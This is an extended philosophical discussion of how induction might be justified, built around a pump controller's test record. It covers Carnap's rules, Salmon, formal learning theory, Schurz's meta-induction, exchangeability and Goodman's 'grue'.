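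The difficulty is that the estimate depends on k, the number of possible outcomes listed. Suppose the controller has passed all three tests. One engineer's report form has two boxes, "pass" and "fail". Another's has four, "pass", "pressure too high", "pressure too low" and "pump did not start". With λ = 2, the first engineer's estimate for a pass is (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8 and the second's is (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

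| Estimate for "pass" after 3 passes in 3 tests | Two types of outcome | Four types of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (straight rule) | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| λ = 20 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| λ without limit | 0.5 | 0.25 |

More tests reduce the difference, but it can still change the customer's decision after 3,000 of them. Given what a flood would cost, the customer should install the pump only if the probability of failure is below about 0.001. With λ = 5, the 3,000 passes make that probability 2.5/3,005, or about 0.0008, on the form with two boxes, and 3.75/3,005, or about 0.0012, on the form with four. So the customer should install the pump if the engineer used the two-box form, but not if the engineer used the four-box form.

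Salmon's second condition, the *criterion of linguistic invariance*, excludes this. It requires that estimates not change when someone describes the same evidence in different but equivalent words. Both engineers saw the same three runs and mean the same thing by "pass", so a rule that gives one 0.8 and the other 0.7 contradicts itself.

Together, the two conditions come close to forcing the straight rule on us. Suppose that the estimate for an outcome depends only on how many of the n runs had that outcome. Now merge "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" into a single outcome, "wrong pressure". The other estimates stay as they were, and the total must still be 1, so the estimate for "wrong pressure" must be the sum of the two estimates that it replaces. Three things follow:

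- An outcome that never occurred gets an estimate of 0, because merging it with another outcome leaves the other's count, and so its estimate, unchanged.
- An outcome that occurred m times gets m times the estimate of an outcome that occurred once.
- An outcome that occurred in all n runs gets an estimate of 1, because every other outcome gets 0.

The only rule that fits is m/n. Its first drawback is that it gives an estimate of exactly zero for anything that has not happened yet, whether there have been three tests or 3,000.

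### What the two conditions leave out

The proof assumed that only the number of occurrences matters. Ian Hacking replied in 1968 that Salmon's conditions are not enough without a symmetry condition, and it is easy to find rules that meet Salmon's conditions but should be excluded.

One such rule counts the first run ten times. If the controller fails its first run and passes the next two, this rule gives a failure rate of 10/12, while the straight rule gives 1/3. Its estimates add up to 1 however the outcomes are classified, and the extra weight on one run makes no difference in the limit. Another is a variant of Carnap's rule that counts half of the imaginary tests as passes and a sixth as each of the three kinds of failure. With λ = 2, its estimate after three passes is 0.8 on either form. Even the "always fails" rule avoids contradiction if it assigns 1 to failure and 0 to passing for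 the first million runs. Salmon could derive a contradiction only from a version that treats every outcome alike, and so also assigns 1 to passing.

To exclude these rules, one must require that all runs count equally and all outcomes be treated alike. These requirements are natural for someone who knows nothing about the controller, but they don't follow from consistency. An engineer who suspects that the relay is wearing out has good reason to give more weight to the latest runs, and one who has tested similar controllers has good reason to expect more passes than failures from the start. Imposing the requirements amounts to assuming that no such reasons apply, and Reichenbach wanted to avoid assumptions of that kind.

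The straight rule also depends on the choice of vocabulary. It leads to contradictions when people apply it to contrived predicates like Goodman's "grue", and *On Vindicating Induction* avoids them by restricting which predicates are admissible. This makes it harder to object to Carnap for choosing a vocabulary before applying his rule, because Salmon does the same.

Carnap would not have objected to the engineers reaching different values, 0.8 and 0.7, because he held that a degree of confirmation always belongs to a language, and the two engineers use different languages. He also did not try to justify his rules by what they achieve in the limit. According to Huber, he held that the reasons for accepting the axioms of inductive logic are a priori and rest on "intuitive judgments concerning inductive validity". Someone with those intuitions can judge which classification of outcomes is reasonable.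 Huber objects that such reasons would be substantial truths known without observation, and Carnap had denied that there are any. The customer has a more practical worry, which is that two competent engineers may have different intuitions about λ, and 3,000 passes are not enough to determine which of them is right.

Salmon never gave up on the project, though he grants in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments have not persuaded most other philosophers. In 1991 he judged that the normalizing conditions and linguistic invariance had brought important progress toward eliminating the other rules but had not eliminated them all.

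### Learning in the limit

Another way to narrow the choice of rules is to ask for more than convergence. Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam took the first steps in this direction in the 1960s, at about the same time as the computer scientist Mark Gold. Putnam criticised Carnap's rules on Reichenbach's own terms, arguing that other methods can detect regularities in a wider range of possible sequences. This work grew into formal learning theory, which Kelly (1991) describes as a fusion of Reichenbach's standards of success with the techniques of logic and the theory of computation.

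The theory starts with a set of rival hypotheses and some background knowledge about which sequences of observations are possible. People learn the truth *in the limit* if, after finitely many observations, they settle permanently on the true hypothesis. They need not know when this has happened; as William James put it, "no bell tolls". A rule is *logically reliable* if people who follow it learn the truth in the limit on every sequence that the background knowledge allows.

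Reliability alone has the same weakness as Reichenbach's guarantee, because it allows any behaviour in the short run. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) therefore adds two aims: to get to the truth quickly and to change one's mind as few times as possible. He illustrates them with emeralds.

Suppose someone examines emeralds one by one and knows that either all of them are green, or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then conclude that the switch happened there. Someone who follows this rule never changes her mind if all the emeralds are green, and changes it exactly once if they are not.

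Someone who has seen ten green emeralds might instead conjecture that the switch will come at number 100. If emeralds 100 to 150 are all green, she must still adopt "all green" eventually for her rule to be reliable, because otherwise she would be wrong forever if no switch came. Suppose she does so after emerald 150. If emerald 151 is blue, she has to change her mind a second time. Choosing a different switching point or waiting longer to adopt "all green" does not help, because for every such rule some possible sequence forces two changes.

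Aiming for few changes does not by itself rule out waiting to see a thousand emeralds before making a conjecture. Someone who waits also changes her mind at most once, since going from no opinion to an opinion doesn't count as a change. But if all emeralds are green, she reaches the truth a thousand emeralds later than necessary, and waiting doesn't get her there sooner than the natural rule on any sequence. Schulte and Kelly proved that the natural rule is the only one that is reliable, has no faster reliable rival in this sense, and minimizes the maximum number of changes.

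Schulte's choice to count changes in the worst case matters, because under a stricter standard he also considers, nobody could ever conjecture "all green". A rule fails that standard if some other reliable rule never needs more changes and sometimes needs fewer. A person about to conjecture "all green" could always wait for one more emerald, since it might be blue and waiting would then spare her a change of mind. After seeing a green one, she could use the same reasoning to wait again.

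Schulte gets the same result in a case that doesn't involve colours, where physicists ask whether a certain particle exists and would detect it sooner or later if it did. They should deny that it exists until they detect it. If they start out believing in it, a long series of failed experiments must eventually make them give up that belief, and a better detector might then find the particle and make them change their minds again. In the customer's case, a failed run plays the role of the detected particle, so the theory recommends that, until a run fails, the customer believe that the controller never fails.

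### Which hypotheses are on the list

Daniel Steel, in *What If the Principle of Induction Is Normative?* (2010), offered learning theory as an answer to Hume. His principle of induction requires that, for some number n, one accepts a generalisation after n or more positive instances and no negative one, and that one rejects it after a counterexample. Steel proved that in the simplest case, where the only hypotheses are a generalisation and its negation, a rule is logically reliable if and only if it follows this principle. A rule with no such n never leads to the generalisation when it is true, and a rule that keeps the generalisation after a counterexample never leads to the negation. Like Reichenbach's proof, Steel's is mathematical, so it avoids Hume's circle.

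Howson (2011), in *No answer to Hume*, argued that formal learning theory can't answer Hume even in principle. Kaiser (2018) recounts the exchange in *Sur le problème de l'induction*. Howson's main objection was that a rule can find the truth only if the truth is among the hypotheses. If the list omits "all emeralds are green" but includes a hypothesis with a colour switch, someone may follow Steel's principle faithfully and never find out that all emeralds are green. Stipulating that the list contains the truth begs the question.

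Steel replied that the hypotheses are part of what defines an inductive problem, so changing the list changes the problem. He had claimed a result only for the simple case, and he thinks one such case is enough to show that Hume's dilemma is false. If a list might be incomplete, people should use a method that adds hypotheses as they go, and that method would have to follow the principle too. Kaiser thinks this reply evades Howson's challenge more than it meets it. He proposes building the list from a hypothesis and its negation, as biologists do when they test a null hypothesis, because one of the two must be true.

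That does secure Steel's theorem for the simple case, but the theorem barely constrains what to infer in the short run, which is the same problem the "always fails" rule raised. It leaves n open, so a customer who accepts "the controller never fails" only after a million passes follows the principle as faithfully as one who accepts it after ten.

Schulte's result for emeralds does constrain the short run, and Howson's objection has more force there, because the natural rule owes its advantage to the list of hypotheses. Suppose the pattern is "green up to number 99, blue from number 100 on", and the hypotheses are that the emeralds follow this pattern for ever, or that they follow it up to some point and have the opposite colour from then on. "All green" is still on the list, since it departs from the pattern at number 100. Someone who expects the switch at 100 changes her mind at most once,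 when an emerald first departs from the pattern. Someone who conjectures "all green" after ten green emeralds can be forced to change her mind twice. If emerald 100 is blue and the emeralds keep following the pattern, she must eventually adopt it, and she must change her mind again if emerald 200 is then green. With this list, the same three aims favour projecting the switch.

Schulte can correctly reply that his recommendations depend on which sequences the background knowledge leaves open, not on the words used to state the hypotheses. But someone who doubts that emeralds will stay green will also doubt that the first list is the right one. The theorem shows what to conjecture once people have agreed on the possibilities, but not which possibilities to admit. Hume's question arises again for whatever experience they rely on to decide that.

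Aiming for few changes of conclusion doesn't help with Reichenbach's own problem. Suppose the customer knows only that the controller's long-run failure rate is either zero or one in ten. An adversary who controls the results can let the pump pass until the customer settles on zero, as any reliable rule must eventually recommend. The adversary can then make it fail often enough to bring the overall rate to one in ten, and keep it there until the customer settles on that, before starting the passes again. No finite record rules out either rate, so whatever reliable rule the customer uses, the adversary can repeat this as many times as he likes before letting the sequence settle down. Schulte acknowledges that the aim of minimising changes has no interesting consequences when there is no upper bound on their number. It therefore can't single out the straight rule from the asymptotic rules that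 raised the problem in the first place.

### Confidence after 3,000 passes

Even when learning theory gives a definite recommendation, it doesn't justify confidence in the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory defends methods by their success at chosen aims, without any guarantee that the results are close to the truth at a given stage. This is because the theory counts changes of mind, and a person who hasn't changed her mind yet may not have met the evidence that would make her do so.

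After 3,000 passes, someone who follows the natural rule conjectures that the controller never fails, but she conjectured the same after one pass and before the first test. She needs an opinion from the start to converge as fast as possible, and she needs this one to change her mind as few times as possible. Huber proves a similar result for a rule that accepts every generalisation without a known counterexample, and he admits that its conjectures are generally "over the top". Given 3,000 warm runs and no cold ones, that rule permits the conclusion that all runs at −20 °C pass, but it also permits the conclusion that they all fail, since neither has a known counterexample.

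The bound of one change gives certainty at a finite time, but only after the change has happened. Once the controller has failed a single run, the customer can be certain that it doesn't always work.

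## Comparing induction with other methods of prediction

A customer who wants to know whether the next run will pass doesn't have to estimate a frequency. The customer could instead ask a soothsayer, or an engineer who has seen the circuit diagram. Reichenbach's third premise, that no method will find a limit where there is none, is trivially true but irrelevant to people who aren't looking for a limit. To cover them, the premise would have to be that no method predicts successfully where there is no limit, which is false.

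The block sequence, in which blocks of passes and failures double in length, is a counterexample, because anyone who knows the pattern can predict every result. Someone who always predicts whichever result has been more frequent so far does much worse. When a new block begins, the old result remains the more frequent one for about a third of the block. All predictions during that third are wrong, so the share of correct predictions keeps swinging between about 1/2 and 2/3.

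Briesen considers this the most devastating objection to Reichenbach. Briesen's example is a soothsayer who foresees whether the next person to eat a death cap mushroom will die, in a world where such deaths have no limiting frequency.

### Testing a soothsayer

Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, quotes a passage from Reichenbach's 1938 book about a clairvoyant who announces the limit of a frequency long before the observations approach it. If the clairvoyant is right, the observed frequency must eventually settle at his figure, so the two can differ only early on. But he might be an impostor, so Reichenbach would compare his forecasts with later observations and, if they agreed well, infer by induction that he will be right in future too.

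According to Briesen, Reichenbach replied that any world with a reliable soothsayer contains a stable frequency, which is how often the soothsayer is right. He held that people who apply the straight rule to the soothsayer's predictions will find it.

This is true, but it concerns the sequence of the soothsayer's successes and failures, not the sequence of test outcomes. Suppose the customer applies the straight rule to the soothsayer's record and finds that 99 per cent of the predictions were correct. The customer then has a reason to follow the soothsayer, and no reason to go on counting passes and failures. Briesen and Schurz both trace this point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Reichenbach's reply defends only induction about methods, not *object-induction*, which is induction applied to events such as the outcomes of tests. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive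 Generalizations*, points out that Reichenbach also did not try to show that an inductivist who recognised a good soothsayer could then predict equally well, which is what Schurz set out to show.

### The prediction game

*Meta-induction* means predicting events by weighing the available prediction methods according to their past success. Schurz studies it with a game taken from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. The game has an endless sequence of events and a finite pool of methods. Before each event, every method yields a prediction. The meta-inductivist then makes her own prediction, using theirs and each method's past success.

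For the pump, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A prediction can be any number from 0 to 1. The *loss* is the distance between the prediction and the result, and the *score* is 1 minus the loss. Someone who predicts 0.8 scores 0.8 if the controller passes and 0.2 if it fails. The *success rate* is the average score so far.

The pool can include the straight rule, an astrologer and other meta-inductivists. The meta-inductivist needs to know their predictions and past scores, but not how they make the predictions. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) leaves out methods she cannot access, on the ground that nobody can use them.

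Briesen shows that the obvious strategy of copying whoever was right last time can fail badly when two methods alternate in being right. Suppose the controller strictly alternates between passing and failing, one engineer always predicts a pass, and another always predicts a failure. Each engineer is right half the time. Someone who copies the engineer who was right last time predicts a pass after every pass and a failure after every failure, and so is wrong on every run from the second onwards.

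Copying the method with the best overall record isn't safe either. Schurz points out that deceivers, methods that start to fail as soon as someone copies them, can reduce the copier's success rate to zero. Suppose that two methods always disagree and the copier always chooses the wrong one. Since one of the two is right on every run, the better method has a success rate of at least 1/2, while the copier's is zero. This can happen to anyone who uses a fixed rule to pick a single method to copy.

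So the meta-inductivist has to combine the predictions of several methods, but weighting each method by its success rate also fails. If the pool contains a perfect soothsayer and someone who is right half the time, their success rates are 1 and 1/2, so the soothsayer's weight settles at 2/3. The combined prediction is perfect when the two agree and scores 2/3 when they don't, so it averages 5/6, and further evidence won't improve it.

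Schurz's remedy is to compare each method with the meta-inductivist herself. A method's *attractivity* is its success rate minus hers. In the simplest version, she gives every method with a positive attractivity a weight equal to it, ignores the others, and predicts the weighted average. Here is how she does with the alternating controller if she starts from a plain average of the two engineers' predictions:

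| Run | Result | Copier's prediction | Copier's score | Meta-inductivist's prediction | Meta-inductivist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (pass) | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 (failure) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

After run 5, for example, the engineer who predicts passes has 3 points, the other engineer has 2, and the meta-inductivist has 1.5. The engineers lead her by 1.5 and 0.5, so she weights their predictions 3 to 1 and predicts 0.75. Her early predictions are poor, but they approach 0.5. After 1,000 runs her success rate is about 0.484, against 0.5 for each engineer. She could do far better if the pool included someone who had noticed the alternation.

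### How far behind she can fall

The general theorem is that the meta-inductivist's success rate either overtakes that of the best method in the pool or falls short of it by an amount that shrinks to zero. It holds for every possible course of events, including the block sequence, worlds with genuine clairvoyants, and worlds where the methods' success rates never converge. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, the theorem provides a guarantee even if no limit exists.

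The short proof for the simple attractivity weights uses each method's lead, which is its total score minus the meta-inductivist's total score. It starts with the sum of the squares of all positive leads.

1. The score of an averaged prediction is never lower than the average of the separate scores. So in any round, the methods she is following don't, on weighted average, extend their leads.
2. The sum of squares therefore grows only through the squares of the changes. A lead changes by at most 1 per round, so with m methods the sum grows by at most m per round.
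3. After n rounds the sum is at most m × n. No single lead can then exceed √(mn), and her success rate is at most √(m/n) below that of any method.

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most √(10/1,000), or 0.1.

Schurz now prefers weights that grow exponentially with a method's total score S, given by exp(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)). The shortfall is then at most √(2 ln m/n) + √(ln m/8)/n, which is about 0.068 for m = 10 methods and n = 1,000 rounds. He also gives a simpler but looser bound of 1.77 × √(ln m/n), or 0.085 in the same case. The change in weights matters most for large pools of methods, because ln m grows much more slowly than m.

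| Largest possible shortfall | Exponential weights | Simple attractivity weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 methods, 1,000 rounds | 0.068 | 0.1 |
| 10 methods, 100,000 rounds | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 methods, 1,000 rounds | 0.118 | 1 (no guarantee) |

Briesen writes that only attractivity-weighted meta-induction is optimal in the short run, and that this solves the problem of asymptotic methods. But he states the simple weights, and according to Schurz the exponential version has the best worst-case bound. The confusion may come from the name, since Schurz calls the exponential version "attractivity-based" as well. Neither version is strictly optimal in the short run, because a meta-inductivist using either can fall behind the best method for a while. Schurz also reports that simple weights do slightly better when events are regular. The reason to prefer exponential weights is a decision to guard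 against the worst case, much like Schulte's decision to count changes of mind in the worst case. Accepting that decision narrows the choice of rule far more than Reichenbach's guarantee did.

The bounds are still wide for the customer, who cared about a failure probability of 0.001. With ten methods, it takes about 4.6 million rounds to bring the guaranteed shortfall down to 0.001. The guarantee is also relative to the pool, so if every method in it is poor, the meta-inductivist will predict poorly too. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all methods without foresight do equally well on average over all possible sequences.

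Acting on these predictions raises a further difficulty, because the proof relies on averaging them. The average may be 0.7, but the customer must either install the pump or not. Schurz discusses two ways around this. The meta-inductivist can choose at random, with probabilities that match the weights, but then the guarantee covers only her expected success, and only if events don't depend on her random choices. Or a group of meta-inductivists can divide up, so that seven out of ten predict a pass and three predict a failure. The guarantee then holds approximately for the group's average success, which might suit a company with hundreds of cellars but is of little use to a customer with only one.

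### From methods back to events

So far the theorem justifies only meta-induction, but Hume asked about object-induction. Schurz therefore adds a second step, which draws on experience. Methods based on object-induction, including those of science, have predicted better than divination or astrology. Meta-induction favours methods with better records, so people now have a justification for favouring object-induction.

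Like the old defence of induction, this argument appeals to induction's own record. But it gets from past success to present trust by meta-induction, which is justified separately by a mathematical theorem, rather than by the rule it defends. A counterinductivist can't copy the argument, because no such theorem supports counterinduction about methods.

Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concludes that the argument comes remarkably close to a justification of induction, with two qualifications. First, object-induction must have been *significantly* more successful than its rivals so far. Second, the argument justifies sticking with induction only for now, which is weaker than justifying the method as such. The meta-inductivist recalculates the weights after every event, so her reasons for trusting object-induction on run 3,001 may no longer hold on run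 3,002.

Sterkenburg later went further, arguing that meta-induction supports object-induction only for the next event, not for the indefinite future. On this view, it can support a prediction about the pump's run 3,001 but not a conclusion about its long-run performance, which a customer who plans to start the pump 50,000 times also needs.

In his 2024 paper, Schurz accepts that the justification holds only for now but denies that this is a defect. Scientists' reasons for accepting a theory also depend on the present evidence, and later evidence can overturn them. He takes the restriction to the next event more seriously, and responds by extending the game to predictions about the distant future and considering methods that treat distant events just like the next one. Carnap's rules do this because they satisfy *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order of the cases makes no difference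 to their joint probability. If such a method has the best record, the meta-inductivist can now recommend it for run 50,000 as well as run 3,001. Schurz acknowledges that this justifies only weakly lawlike generalisations, and that laws that hold for all eternity require principles that go beyond predictive success.

The answer helps the customer only if a good record on next-run predictions is a reason to trust predictions about run 50,000. A relay that gradually wears out could make the later predictions wrong without affecting the earlier ones. Building a record of predictions made 50,000 runs ahead would mean waiting 50,000 runs to check the first one.

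### Who is in the pool

The second step also depends on which methods are in the pool. Tomoji Shogenji, one of Schurz's critics, considers methods modelled on Goodman's "grue". One such method is to predict a pass through run 3,000 and a failure on every later run. After 3,000 passes, it has the same perfect record as always predicting a pass. If the pool contains only these two methods, they get equal weight, and the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5 for run 3,001.

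Schurz first replies that he is comparing methods that people have actually used, and nobody has used that one. But he agrees that the theoretical problem is serious, since someone could add such methods to the pool. There are far too many of them to track, because the number of ways to combine methods grows exponentially with the number of switches. He therefore tracks only the basic methods from which the others can be built, here induction and counterinduction. A suitable variant of meta-induction that tracks only these two does as well in the long run as any method that switches between them, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Since counterinduction has failed on almost every run, induction gets nearly all the weight and the prediction for run 3,001 is close to 1.

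That is the sensible prediction, but it depends on treating plain induction as basic and the switching method as a compound. Someone who took the switching method and its opposite as basic would have to describe plain induction as a method that switches at run 3,001. Schurz restricts his starting methods to those he calls qualitative, much as Salmon restricted predicates to exclude "grue".

The original theorem also assumes that the pool of methods never changes, whereas people keep inventing new ones. In a 2019 follow-up paper, Sterkenburg argued that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool. Schurz responded with a theorem for pools that grow without bound but more slowly than exponentially. The bound on the shortfall suggests why some such condition is needed, since it depends on (ln m)/n, which still goes to zero if m grows like n² but not if m grows like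 eⁿ.

Briesen asks why scientists shouldn't replace object-induction with meta-induction, if meta-induction is the method that has the proof. Schurz answers that meta-induction achieves nothing without competent methods to draw on. He recommends adding it to a good set of methods, and thinks people should keep improving those methods.

### Disagreement about the record

Pitts accepts that meta-induction is optimal as a response to Hume, but doubts that it leads to object-induction. In the game, the meta-inductivist has a perfect memory of every prediction and every result. Real people know most of the past from testimony, and they disagree about it. Schurz had written that we know from experience that noninductive strategies have not been successful. Pitts objects that people who trust prophets or fortune-tellers don't believe this. They presumably think their methods have worked, or they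 wouldn't use them.

Such people also depart from induction only rarely. Like everyone else, they expect bread to nourish them. Pitts takes an example from the philosopher John Clendinnen, who imagined a clairvoyant. The clairvoyant normally accepts scientific predictions but contradicts them two or three times and turns out to be right. If the clairvoyant then dies or retires, a meta-inductivist might never have enough predictions to tell skill from luck.

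Pitts shows that people reasoned from track records in this way long before Reichenbach. In Herodotus, King Croesus sends messengers to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day, what he is doing at that moment. On that day he boils a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron, thinking that nobody could guess it. The priestess at Delphi describes the dish correctly, so Croesus decides to trust Delphi. The Stoics later defended divination by citing a large collection of fulfilled oracles.

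A modern reader will say that these stories are unreliable. If the reason is that oracles and miracles go against everything we have observed, the reader is using object-induction to remove reports from the record that was supposed to justify it. Pitts thinks this happens often, because there is seldom any testimony against a reported miracle, only an inference that it can't have happened.

Schurz replies that the evidence fails for other reasons. He accepts a report of an event only if several independent observers recorded it in terms that everyone can check and, where possible, others can reproduce the event. He knows of no miracle report that meets these standards. He adds, following Hume, that the world's many religions report miracles in support of incompatible doctrines, so most of the reports must be false. If a prophecy did meet the standards, he would count it in the prophet's favour.

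Pitts finds the standards so strict that they seem designed to exclude one-off events in the distant past. He thinks that failing them might be a reason to suspend judgement about a report, but not to count it as false. Schurz's standards are reasonable, and Croesus's story, which has a single source, clearly fails them. But they don't follow from the theorem. Schurz values independent witnesses because their agreement makes an event more probable if each is more reliable than chance, and people learn from experience how reliable witnesses are. The second step is therefore weakest against the people Schurz most wanted to convince, and strongest where nobody disputes the record, as with the manufacturer's 3,000 tests.

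### Applying the straight rule to methods

Briesen proposes a simpler repair that needs no weights. He keeps the straight rule but applies it to the methods' records, which he calls method-induction. He defines a method as reliable if the limiting relative frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, say 0.8. Then he repeats Reichenbach's argument one level up:

1. Either there is a reliable method for predicting events or there is not.
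2. If there is one, anyone who applies the straight rule to its record will identify it in the long run.
3. If there is none, nobody will find one by any procedure.
4. So method-induction is at least as good as any other way of finding reliable methods.

The soothsayer no longer refutes the third premise, because consulting a soothsayer who predicts well where the frequencies of events have no limit is a reliable method, and so the second premise applies. Briesen then takes the same second step as Schurz and applies the straight rule to the methods people have used. By that rule, scientific methods have the best record, so we should regard them as reliable.

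His version has some advantages. People can use it for methods that yield general laws, by counting how many of the laws turned out false, and they don't have to express predictions as numbers between 0 and 1. It is also much easier to explain to a sceptic about science. Its conclusion is about a method's reliability, not just its next prediction, so it seems to avoid Sterkenburg's objection.

Briesen's proposal avoids the objection only by giving up the finite bounds. He defines reliability by a limit, so a method that has been right in 90 per cent of cases so far could still have a limiting frequency of zero. Rival asymptotic rules are also a problem again, including one that rates Delphi 100 per cent reliable for the first million predictions. Briesen concedes that both problems carry over and that Schurz has a decisive advantage here. His proposal answers the soothsayer, but the customer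 must still make a blind posit, now about methods.

Briesen's definition of reliability also excludes some useful methods. A method whose share of correct predictions kept oscillating between 0.81 and 0.99 would have no limit, and so would not count as reliable. Briesen is willing either to accept this or to relax the definition to require only that the share stay within a certain range. The straight rule does not count as reliable on the block sequence either, because its share of correct predictions oscillates between 1/2 and 2/3 forever.

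### Predictions that never get a score

Schurz's and Briesen's arguments both depend on knowing how earlier predictions turned out. In the prediction game, the meta-inductivist learns each result before the next round begins, and she updates her weights only when scores come in. Schurz allows her to predict several future events at once, but she can't learn from those predictions until the events happen.

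Some decisions produce no score for the options people turn down. A customer who leaves the pump in its box never finds out whether it would have worked. Some versions of meta-induction handle such cases, but Schurz notes that they have to give every option some weight regardless of its record, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker. The player has to keep exploring and so faces the same danger as Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agents.

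A method may have a long record on predictions unlike the one it is now needed for. In the unfinished draft *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, Huegerich (2025) ties a method's record to a "prediction class", a set of similar tasks, and allows that people may disagree about which past tasks belong in it. For example, Croesus tested the oracle at Delphi by asking what he was cooking, then consulted it about a war with Persia and received advice that proved disastrously ambiguous.

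The customer's pool might contain one engineer who predicts a pass at every temperature and another who predicts a pass from 0 °C upwards and a failure below. Both were right on all 3,000 tests, so they have equal weight, and the meta-inductivist's prediction for a run at −20 °C is 0.5. If nine engineers predicted a pass at that temperature and one predicted a failure, all with equal weight, it would be 0.9, even though the controller and the test results would be the same. One scored run at −20 °C would start to change the engineers' relative weights. If the controller never runs below 0 °C, their weights stay equal however many warmer tests the manufacturer adds.

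## Identifying the uniformity that the inference needs

The engineer who expects a pass at −20 °C and the engineer who expects a failure have seen the same 3,000 results, but they disagree about how cold runs resemble warm ones. An induction has to assume some particular resemblance between observed and unobserved cases, although Hume's phrase for the missing assumption, that nature is uniform, suggests that there is only one thing to assume. Nobody thinks that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in every respect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that is no reason to expect the same on the next one. The possible assumptions differ a great deal in what they allow the customer to conclude.

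### Four assumptions about the controller

The weakest assumption is Reichenbach's, that the failure rate has a limit. This assumption doesn't support any estimate, because 3,000 passes are compatible with any limit.

Exchangeability is a stronger assumption. It means that the order of the runs makes no difference to their joint probability, so a record of 100 runs with one failure is just as probable with the failure on run 1 as on run 100. A still stronger assumption is that the runs are independent draws with a fixed chance of failure, so each run is equally likely to fail whatever happened on the others. Tested and later runs then come from the *same source*, which means that the same process draws them with the same probabilities. Statisticians can use this assumption to calculate a bound on the chance of failure.

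The customer might also assume a specific law, such as that between −40 and 40 °C the controller works at every temperature above some threshold and at none below it. Under that law, a single pass at −20 °C would guarantee a pass at every temperature from there up to 40 °C. Without a cold test, the warm passes show only that the threshold is no higher than the coldest temperature tested.

| Assumption | What it excludes | What the customer can conclude from 3,000 passes |
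|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a limit | A failure rate that swings for ever | Nothing about its value |
| The runs are exchangeable | Wear, or any other trend | A probability for the next run, given a prior opinion about the failure rate |
| The runs are independent draws with a fixed chance | A chance that changes, or that depends on earlier results | An upper bound on the chance of failure, at a chosen level of confidence |
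| The controller works above a threshold temperature and not below it | Random failures, and failures at scattered temperatures | A pass at every temperature from the coldest test up to 40 °C |

A fixed chance implies exchangeability, and exchangeability implies that an endless sequence has a limit with probability 1. The threshold law has no clear place in this order because it is about temperatures rather than the sequence of runs. It is also the only assumption in the table that connects warm runs with cold ones. Someone who relies on one of the others must still decide whether a cold run belongs in the same sequence.

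### What exchangeability commits people to

Bruno de Finetti proved that if a person's probabilities for an endless series of runs are exchangeable, they are exactly those of someone who thinks the runs are independent draws with a fixed chance of passing, but who may be unsure what that chance is.

For example, suppose that half of all controllers never fail and the other half have a loose wire, which makes them fail half their runs at random. The customer doesn't know which kind this one is. The probability that the first run passes is 3/4. A pass followed by a failure has probability 1/8, and so does a failure followed by a pass, so the order doesn't matter. But the customer can still learn from the results, because one pass makes it more likely that the controller is sound and raises the probability that the next run passes to 5/6. After ten passes, the probability that the next run passes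 is about 0.9995.

De Finetti's theorem is the converse. Anyone who thinks that the order is irrelevant already has the probabilities that some story like the one about loose wires would give, so the customer doesn't have to start with such a story.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Whether a run is past or future depends on its place in the order. If the runs are exchangeable, that place doesn't matter, so the customer has no more reason to expect a failure on run 3,001 than on run 12.

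Exchangeability is a substantial assumption, and it is often false. If the relay is wearing out, failures are more probable late in the record than early. Anyone who assumes exchangeability must also ignore patterns in the order of results, treating 100 runs that strictly alternate between passing and failing as the same evidence as 50 passes followed by 50 failures.

Exchangeability has weaker versions. *Markov exchangeability* takes account of how often one result follows another, so it allows people to notice the alternation. *Partial exchangeability* sorts the cases into kinds and treats the order as irrelevant only within each kind. The customer could treat warm runs as interchangeable with one another, and cold runs likewise, but not a warm run with a cold one. That seems right for a controller that nobody has tested in frost. But the warm results then bear on the cold ones only as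 far as the customer already had an opinion about how the two failure rates are related.

People make the same assumptions whenever they test something on one sample and use it on another. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky discuss researchers who test a trained program on held-back data and then expect similar accuracy on new data. The usual justification is that all the data are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable. Spelda and Stritecky object that both assumptions are claims about the world that themselves need inductive support, so the justification is circular.

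### Resemblance in which respect

Cases are exchangeable only with respect to particular properties, such as passing or failing. Goodman's word "grue" shows why the choice of property matters. Something is *grue* if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is green, and therefore also grue. If we infer that all emeralds are grue, we should expect those first observed after t to be blue.

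A similar word for the pump, *pails*, refers to testing instead of time. A run pails if it is one of the manufacturer's tests and passes, or is not one of them and fails. All 3,000 tests passed, so they all pailed.

> All observed runs have pailed. So the next run will pail.

This inference has the same form as the one the customer wants to make. But the next run, in the customer's cellar, isn't one of the manufacturer's tests, so it pails only if it fails.

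Whether "pail" or "pass" looks like an artificial compound depends on which words one starts with, as Goodman showed for "grue". Suppose a run *fasses* if it is a test and fails, or is not a test and passes. Someone who grew up with "pail" and "fass" would have to define a pass as a run that pails if it is a test and fasses if it is not, and would think "pass" was the artificial word. "Pail" would even be the better description if the maker had programmed the controller to recognise the test bench and work properly only there.

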